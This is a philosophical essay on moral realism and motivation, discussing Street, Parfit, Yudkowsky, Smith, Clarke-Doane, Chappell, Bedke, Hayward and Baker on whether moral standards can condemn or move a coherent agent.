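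Street defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays in a paper called "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguished two versions of him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. It is almost as though a different man took over his body once a week, and much of what seems crazy about him comes from this conflict between his preferences on different days.

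In the second version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday pain on Tuesdays either. During the operation he is calm and detached, perhaps like a monk walking over hot coals. Since he never regrets his choices, it is less clear that he is irrational.

*Against a Defense* replies that Indy may not really be suffering on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that his pain had stopped bothering him. If so, he is avoiding suffering like everyone else. To test this, suppose that he has to choose between two experiences:

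- intense suffering on Tuesday, with his captors first making him believe that it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment doesn't help;
- moderate suffering on Wednesday.

If he chooses Wednesday, he wasn't indifferent to Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he will go through agony just because it falls on a Tuesday, and he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good reply to the claim that Indy makes indifference to Tuesdays look sane. But it doesn't prove that the man who chooses the Tuesday agony is making a mistake, and *Against a Defense* relies on intuition here. As Walden describes Street's general view, a person who can knowingly and coherently stay indifferent to Tuesday pain has no reason to avoid that pain. Street can say that such a man would be so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our reaction to him. Most people will still find it easier to believe that he is wrong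 than that he isn't, and that gives realism some support.

But it gives little support to a moral standard. Parfit also describes a man who cares greatly about anyone within a mile of his home and very little about people a quarter of a mile further on. He calls this irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. But he says that a man who cares about nobody else, though deplorable, may not be irrational. The murderer draws no arbitrary line if he is equally happy to kill anyone. Parfit would need to add that reason requires us to care about other people's needs before he could call the murderer irrational, and he deliberately leaves that claim open in *Reasons and Persons*.

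### A fixed standard that others needn't care about

In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky proposed that "right" names a fixed standard, made up roughly of the things human beings care about, such as life, happiness, fairness and freedom, together with the arguments that would move them if they thought further. On this account, the murder pill could change what Gandhi wants, but murder would still be wrong even if everyone in the world took the pill.

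One of his stories is about creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They approve of heaps of 7 and 13 and disapprove of heaps of 8. They have never put it this way, but the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. If they all came to admire a heap of 91, they would be mistaken, because 91 is 7 × 13, and a clever pebble sorter could show the others why. In the same way, people could all agree about what is right and still be wrong.

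Human beings can see which heaps have a prime number of pebbles without wanting to build any. Yudkowsky thinks that a pebble sorter could likewise know that murder is wrong and not care. It would have a different goal, but it wouldn't be mistaken about morality or anything else. Parfit, by contrast, thinks that an agent who ignores another's agony is ignoring a reason.

Yudkowsky's standard is objective in the sense used so far, since the murderer's wants don't affect whether his killings are wrong. But so is the standard of prime heaps, and so is Freeman's "blort", since nobody's wants affect whether a description contains the letter "s". Standards that don't depend on the agent are easy to find. Eugene presumably wanted one he had some reason to follow over the others. Yudkowsky can recommend ours only by its own measure, though he would ask what other measure anyone could use.

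Choosing a standard differs from choosing a unit of measurement because standards can conflict. People chose the metre, but a table is two metres long whatever anyone thinks, and measuring it in yards doesn't contradict that. A pebble sorter, however, might want to clear away a village to make room for a heap.

Disagreement is also a problem for the account. If "right" names what the speaker's own kind cares about, a pebble sorter who says the village should be removed isn't contradicting the villagers, although they plainly disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky expects humans to have enough psychology in common for the word to mean the same thing to all of them. This hope is much like Smith's, but limited to humans. If the murderer cared about different things however long he reflected, Yudkowsky could still call him wrong, but he would have to explain why the murderer's own use of "right"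 doesn't name a different standard.

| Standard | What it consists of | Can it condemn a coherent agent? | Must it move that agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | True beliefs | Only for wants that rest on a false belief | Only through what she already wants |
| Coherence | Preferences that fit together | No | Not unless she cares about the cost of incoherence |
| Full information | What she would want if she knew the facts | Yes, if the facts would change her | Once she takes them in |
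| Williams | Sound deliberation from her present motives | Only if she has deliberated badly | Yes, if she deliberates well |
| Convergence | What all fully rational agents would want | Yes, if they would agree | Yes, if she is fully rational |
| Agency | What every agent is committed to | It would show that she isn't really coherent | Yes, if she is rational |
| Realism | Truths about what is worth wanting | Yes | No |
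| Yudkowsky | A fixed standard based on human values | Yes | No |

A standard is sure to move someone only if it connects with something in her, and other agents may lack that thing. Realists and Yudkowsky can condemn the murderer whatever he is like, but they can't guarantee that he will care. Smith and Korsgaard hoped to find something that every rational agent has and that rules out murder. The nearest candidate is the bare ability to have and pursue aims, which the murderer also has.

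## What to do if the standard contradicts one's preferences

The contented murderer could agree with a realist that he is wrong to want to kill, and still carry on killing. Freeman wanted to know what his opponents on LessWrong would do in the same position, if they found an objective basis for saying what they should prefer and it differed from what they do prefer. He could think of only two answers.

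If the standard contradicts your preferences, you might still act no differently. Freeman said he would then ask whether morality affected your behaviour in practice, and he thought the claim that it is an important concept would fail. Or you might do the moral thing, at least on days when you had enough willpower. Freeman said his own situation would then differ from yours only in vocabulary, because he called everything that drives a person a preference. In his terms, if morality drives you, you already prefer to follow it.

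One of his opponents replied, "Follow morality." We should consider the answer nobody in the thread gave before deciding whether this reply was a concession.

### Doing nothing differently

Suppose a man who loves bullfights learns that he shouldn't enjoy them but keeps his season ticket. He may still stop taking his children, vote for a ban or feel ashamed on the way home. If he does any of these, the standard has made a practical difference to him, even though he has failed to change the preference that violates it.

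Even if he changed nothing, other people could close the bullring because it was wrong. Freeman would answer that those people must want to end bullfighting, and that this desire is what closes the ring. That may be so, but we would still have to ask where the desire came from. One person's indifference to a standard doesn't show that it influences no one.

### Following the standard

Freeman's other answer depends on the word "already". In his broad sense of "preference", anyone who follows a standard prefers to follow it. This is true by definition, so it can't show whether a person had the preference before she learned what the standard required.

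Two women might give up meat after learning that eating it is wrong. One has always wanted to do whatever is right. The other had no such general wish, but wanted to stop once she understood what was wrong with eating meat. A realist like Nagel can say that the discovery produced the second woman's preference. A follower of Hume will reply that something in her, perhaps a dislike of cruelty, must have been ready to respond. If that readiness counts as a preference, Freeman is right about her too, but only because he has stretched the word to cover a capacity to be persuaded. Peterdjones similarly complained that Freeman's theory covered only the nearest causes of behaviour, when reasoning and experience also influence what people prefer.

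Carlsmith describes people who put the standard ahead of their own preferences. Some of Carlsmith's friends are moral realists, and most of these are total utilitarians, who judge a world by the total happiness in it. Their view implies that an enormous number of barely happy lizards would be better than a human utopia. They would choose the utopia if they could do as they liked. They think morality could have been much nicer, but they try to live by the one they believe is true.

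These friends fit Freeman's second answer, since they want to follow the true morality whatever it turns out to be. But they differ from Freeman in substance as well as wording. If they discovered that the lizards didn't matter, they would change their plans, while someone who simply wanted more happy lizards would not.

### A reason to change one's other preferences

A wish to follow the standard can give a person an instrumental reason to change what else he wants. Suppose a manager enjoys humiliating his trainees, learns that this is wrong, and wants to do what is right. He works 200 days a year and has an opportunity every day. If he is too tired to restrain himself one day in ten, he will humiliate somebody

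200 × 0.1 = 20 times a year.

A therapist who could remove the urge would keep him from committing 20 wrongs a year, so he has the same kind of reason to see her as the diver has to go running. If he had perfect self-control, he would not have this reason, because he would never act on the urge.

But he may also want not to be the sort of man who enjoys humiliating people. In that case, he has a reason to see the therapist even if he never gives in, because he wants to be rid of the urge itself. The argument for keeping one's preferences depends on the assumption that a preference affects what its owner cares about only through her behaviour. That assumption is false here, as it is for Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate. This is a second reason why Freeman and Peterdjones were wrong to agree that there is no instrumental motive for changing one's preferences, and it doesn't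 depend on anyone offering marbles or threatening an attack.

The manager's motive depends on what he believes the standard is. If a preacher convinced him that he ought to hate foreigners, his wish to have the right preferences would lead him to cultivate hatred just as conscientiously.

Freeman could reply that the manager's most basic preference, to do and want what is right, never changes. If he comes to want his trainees to be happy only because he thinks it is right to want this, the new preference is derived from the old one. This seems correct, but it makes his kindness look rather odd.

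### Caring about what is right as such

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith distinguished wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting the particular things that are right, such as a friend's recovery or a fair trial. Philosophers call the first a *de dicto* desire and the second a *de re* desire. Smith argued that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the people they love, and that someone who cared about these only because they were right would have a fetish for morality.

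Smith used the charge of fetishism against the view that a moral judgement moves only people who have some separate desire to act on it. Suppose a good person intends to vote for one party, and an argument convinces her that she ought to vote for another. Her motivation will normally change with her judgement. If the judgement doesn't motivate her by itself, the obvious explanation for the change is that she wants to do whatever is right, a desire Smith considered a fetish.

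Bernard Williams had a similar worry about a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had one thought too many, since she might reasonably have hoped that the first would be enough.

In *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, Chappell accepts the charge for ordinary cases, even though he is a realist. Someone who wants only whatever is desirable, and wants other people's happiness merely as an instance of it, treats those people almost as means. Chappell also thinks that people who say they are doing something unpleasant because it is right are usually indicating what kind of reason they have. The reason itself is something more specific, such as a promise or somebody's need.

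However, he makes an exception for moral uncertainty. Suppose you know everything about the minds of chickens, including how weakly their mental states are connected over time, but you don't know whether it is wrong to kill a happy chicken painlessly. No further fact about chickens would settle this. You want to know whether the chicken has the kind of interest in surviving that matters, and it seems reasonable to let your decision depend on the answer.

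The manager is another exception, because he doesn't yet care about his trainees. If he waited until he did, he might never go to the therapist. His only motive for going is his wish to do what is right, and his trainees will be glad he has it. If the therapy works, he will start to care about them directly, so acting on a fetish can help someone lose it.

A person can also have both kinds of motive at once. A mother may look after her son simply because she loves him, and still be ready to treat him differently if she finds she has been unfair to his sister. Smith's charge applies to someone who has only the general desire. Carlsmith's friends are closer to this than most people, since they told him they would be much less interested in helping others if they stopped believing in moral truth.

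### Whether knowing what one ought to do settles what to do

Someone who knows what the standard requires still has to decide whether to do it. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that no amount of moral knowledge can settle that decision. He is responding to Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025), which defends the view that people often state and know moral truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Williamson thinks there are so many properties that any moral predicate picks one out, which makes moral realism easy to establish.

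Clarke-Doane agrees, but points out that if properties are this plentiful, there are also alternatives to morality. Suppose you ought to kill one person to save five. Letting the five die has a different but similar property, which Clarke-Doane describes by saying that you "ought-twin" to do it. Even if you know both facts, you still have to decide which to act on. That you ought to act on the first doesn't settle the matter, because you ought-twin to act on the second.

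Clarke-Doane thinks that someone can know that an act is good, obligatory and rational, and still ask whether to do it. He calls this a new open question, after Moore's question of whether what is useful is good. In his view, people who know about both standards are no better placed than Yudkowsky's pebble sorters, who could know that murder is wrong and not care.

Finding out which property the English word "ought" refers to does not help either. If an expert who knew everything about language told you that, given what the word means, you "ought" to kill someone, that would be a poor reason to do it.

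One of four replies Clarke-Doane considers on Williamson's behalf is that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane accepts that this may be true but thinks it misses the point, because he is asking how to decide what to do, and a person can wonder about that without lacking motivation.

Another reply is that "ought" picks out a more natural property than "ought-twin", meaning one that matches the real divisions in the world. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to cover exactly the foods that contain a certain chemical element. That makes its word more natural, but it doesn't give its members better taste. If "natural" instead means something like "worth caring about", there will be a rival notion, "natural-twin", by which "ought-twin" ranks higher.

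Williamson could also give up the view that properties are plentiful and deny that there is any such thing as what you ought-twin to do. Even then, Clarke-Doane says, you could ask whether to take moral properties into account at all. He quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".

The last reply denies that there are two questions, because concluding that you ought to kill the one just is settling whether to kill him. Clarke-Doane asks what "settle" means here. If it names a factual relation, that relation will have a twin too. If it expresses a commitment to act, then a commitment, rather than knowledge, closes the question. Non-cognitivists have always said this, since they think that moral judgements express attitudes or decisions and don't mainly describe facts.

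Chappell gives realists a better answer than any of these. He thinks moral properties are purely normative, meaning that nobody can fully describe them without words like "good" and "reason". We can ask whether an act that lengthens people's lives is good, because that description doesn't mention goodness, but to raise the same doubt about goodness itself we would have to ask whether what is good is good. Chappell adds that anyone who judges something good and isn't moved at all is failing to respond to what she takes to be a reason.

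Clarke-Doane can grant all this, since he never doubted that what is good is good. Still, Chappell's answer makes the rival standard look less impressive. A Saturday dive also starts at an even number of minutes past the hour, but the diver doesn't wonder whether to be guided by that, because she has no reason to be. Asking for a reason is asking the ordinary question of what she ought to do, and "ought-twin" sounds like a competing answer partly because of its name. Once she knows everything that counts for and against going, all that remains is to go or stay at home, and learning another fact would not be doing either.

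Clarke-Doane is right that knowing what one ought to do is different from deciding to do it. This is a serious problem only for realists who expected moral facts to settle the decision too. Carlsmith avoids the gap between knowing and deciding by treating ethics as a very general way of deciding what to do, with no separate stage of finding out what one should do. But on this view, a murderer who decides to kill hasn't overlooked anything, which realists wanted to deny.

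Clarke-Doane also doubts that moral knowledge is necessary. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning, that you can reach him and that he will die if you don't. You don't need to know that rescuing him would be good. Clarke-Doane supports this with Williams's "one thought too many" objection and Smith's charge of fetishism. The argument is convincing about the child but less so about the chickens, where someone who knows all the non-moral facts can still be unable to decide what to do.

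### If the standard commended cruelty

So far the standard has required people to be kinder, but "Follow morality" doesn't mention kindness. In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky imagines finding an objective morality written on a stone tablet in the fabric of the universe. It reads "Pain Is Good". He asks what you would have hoped to read, and suggests that perhaps you should just do that. He points out that most people would drag a child off a railway line even if nothing justified it, but hardly anyone would try to maximize the number of their descendants unless they thought it was right.

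He worries that words such as "God" and "morality" can switch off people's consciences. His evidence is a 1966 study by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin, who gave 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 the biblical story of Joshua destroying Jericho and killing everyone in it. Another 168 children read the same story with Joshua replaced by a General Lin in ancient China.

| | Joshua | General Lin |
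|---|---|---|
| Approved | 66% | 7% |
| Partly disapproved | 8% | 18% |
| Totally disapproved | 26% | 75% |

The study suggests that a respected name can make a massacre look acceptable. It doesn't show that the children would have approved of anything done in God's name, because they may have assumed that God had a good reason or that Joshua's enemies deserved it. A person whose only moral motive is to do whatever is right has little protection against anyone who can convince her that something dreadful is right.

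A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that he would try to obey the tablet. He has an intuition that pain is bad, but people also have intuitions that they are always right and that believing something hard enough makes it true. If the tablet showed that his intuition about pain was also mistaken, he would try to ignore that intuition. He argued that he couldn't simply write his own tablet, because a psychopath could do the same.

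That last remark is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's suggestion, but the commenter assumes that the tablet is about morality. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky asks whether there could be a morality that human beings would never find appealing and that no argument could move them to accept, and if so, what would make it a morality and not just a stone with "Thou shalt murder" carved on it. This seems the right question. If the diver's gauge showed more air after every breath, she would conclude that the needle was measuring something else, or nothing, rather than that breathing fills the tank.

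### Moral objections to realism

Matthew Bedke and Max Hayward think realists can't dismiss the tablet so easily. They object to non-naturalism, the kind of realism that Parfit and Enoch defend. It holds that moral facts are a distinct kind of fact and have no effect on anything we could observe.

Bedke imagines a reliable Oracle who reports that a certain non-natural property belongs to most, but not all, of the things we think are bad. Suppose torturing animals lacks it. Bedke thinks non-naturalists would be immoral if they concluded that torturing animals is all right. They would be like someone who stopped caring about a person's pain because of the direction of the winds on Mars. But if they believe that badness is a non-natural property and ignore the Oracle's report, they seem irrational.

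Chappell replied in *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019) that he would give up non-naturalism sooner than believe that torturing animals is all right. He sees nothing irrational in this, because he is more confident that such torture is wrong than he is in any theory of what badness is. He also denies that non-naturalists care about the wrong thing. In his view, the animal's pain makes the torture bad, and the pain does not need badness added to it in order to matter.

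Chappell adds that the puzzle doesn't depend on non-naturalism. Suppose the Oracle rolls a 100-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 99, she will use "F" to mean "bad", and if it lands on 100, she will use it to mean something else. She then lists everything that is F, and the list contains everything you think is bad except torturing animals.

With some invented numbers, one can work out what to conclude. Say you had given one chance in a million to torturing animals being all right, and that if F meant something else, there would be one chance in ten of hearing this particular list. The probabilities to compare are:

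- F means "bad" and torturing animals is all right: 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001;
- F means something else and the list comes out this way: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The second is about a thousand times as likely, so you should conclude that the Oracle isn't talking about badness. But suppose her list differs from your beliefs only in giving extra weight to the suffering of the worst off, a view you had given a probability of 0.2. The first figure then becomes 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, and you should probably change your mind. Chappell thinks both reactions are reasonable.

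Bedke could still object that the first list has made you slightly less sure about the animals, raising your doubt from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If that seems too much, you can start with a smaller doubt, or with none.

Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, objects to Parfit's claim that nothing would matter if there were no non-natural moral facts. Hayward compares this to a baseball fan who sincerely says that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight. We judge people partly by what would change their minds about their obligations. A man may reconsider what he owes his partner if she has been deceiving him for five years. But a man who would stop caring about his partner if she put on weight is a worse partner for it, even if she never does.

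Non-natural facts have no effects, so without them everything else about her would be the same, including her pain and the promises he made to her. Hayward thinks it would be a betrayal to stop comforting her because of a discovery in metaphysics.

*Kowtowing to a Non-natural Realm*, in which Bedke continues the argument, reports Enoch's reply that such conditionals are junk knowledge. You can know one but can't use it to learn anything new. For example, you may know that if you have no brain, you have no thoughts. If a surgeon told you that your skull was empty, you would give up the conditional rather than conclude that you had never had a thought. Similarly, a realist who became convinced that there were no non-natural facts could give up the claim that morality needs them.

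Hayward anticipated something like this. He suspects that many non-naturalists would simply switch to another theory of morality, but says he is criticizing their theory, not their psychology. A utilitarian whose theory requires pushing a man off a bridge can't defend it by promising to abandon it when he faces that choice. Hayward also asks why non-naturalists insist on non-natural facts if morality could survive without them.

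His last question is good, but the comparison with the bridge is weaker. The utilitarian's theory requires him to push the man while he still accepts the theory. Accepting Parfit's theory includes believing that the facts exist, so it doesn't require anyone who still accepts it to abandon a partner.

### Why a cruel standard may be impossible

Realists have a more direct answer to the tablet. They usually think that basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, just as 7 couldn't have been even. If cruelty is wrong, it couldn't be right by the true standard in any possible situation, so nobody will ever have to choose between following that standard and avoiding cruelty.

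Hayward replies that we also judge people by their attitudes to the impossible. He argues that Doctor Who can't exist, because changing the past involves a contradiction, but that it would still be wicked to be willing to torture him. He also points out that "if this is true, it is necessarily true" doesn't show that a claim is true. Believers say the same about God, and some of them later become atheists. A realist should therefore have some idea of what she would do if she came to think she had been wrong.

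This shows that the question about the tablet makes sense, but a realist can answer it without becoming cruel. She can say that she would doubt any apparent discovery that cruelty was right, as Chappell would doubt the Oracle.

However, a slave owner who was sure that slavery was right could have used the same grounds to dismiss an Oracle who condemned it. If people accept a standard only when it agrees with their deepest convictions, it can't correct those convictions when they are bad. The slave owner would have found it harder to dismiss an argument that started from something he already accepted, such as that it would be wrong to sell his own children. The tablet comes with no such argument. Someone who learns only that cruelty is right, with no explanation of what is good about it, has far more reason to doubt the tablet than to start hurting people.

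### Whether moral demands come first

Peterdjones said that morality was the ultimate way of evaluating things. Even a standard that required nothing terrible could require a great deal, and a person might wonder why morality should take priority. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take his throne. Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, argues that neither morality nor self-interest overrides the other in a case like this.

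It is hard to say which standard could rank them, since morality ranks moral demands first and self-interest ranks the shepherd's own interests first. Smith observes in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* that people judge conduct from many such standpoints, some as local as the rules of a club. To show that one standpoint outranks the rest, we seem to need a further, neutral standpoint and an explanation of why it has authority.

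In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Baker argues that there is no such neutral standard. You morally ought to give your spare money to charity but prudentially ought to invest it. The evidence may require you to doubt a friend's innocence while loyalty forbids it. Baker argues that we should reject the question of what you *really* ought to do in these cases. He thinks the only coherent account of a plain "ought", one that isn't moral, prudential or of any other particular kind, has preposterous implications about what people should do.

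One might hope to settle the matter by adding everything up. Suppose giving the money away scores 10 morally and 1 prudentially, and investing it scores 2 and 6. If the two standpoints count equally, giving comes out ahead, by 11 to 8. If prudence counts double, investing wins by

2 + (2 × 6) = 14 to 10 + (2 × 1) = 12.

The sum doesn't help a person choose the weights. Moral reasons would support different weights than prudential reasons would, and if she picks the weights herself, she has already decided how much morality and prudence each matter to her.

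Baker's view is hardest to believe when one of the demands is trivial. If a guest starts choking during a toast, etiquette may forbid interrupting the speaker, but everyone at the table would think they should help anyway. A sceptic about the plain "ought" can reply that this seems obvious because they all care far more about the guest than about the toast. That explains their agreement, but it also implies that a diner who let the guest choke because he cared more about the toast would have done what he ought by one standard and not by another, and that there is no answer to which standard he should have followed.

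Defenders of a plain "ought" can reply that the other kinds don't commit anyone to acting. A person can say that etiquette requires her to stay silent and still shout for help without feeling any conflict, because she hasn't yet said what she ought to do. If so, deciding to help commits her to thinking that saving the guest matters more than good manners, and not only from the moral point of view. But this commitment doesn't prove her right, and the diner who decides to stay silent is committed to the opposite view.
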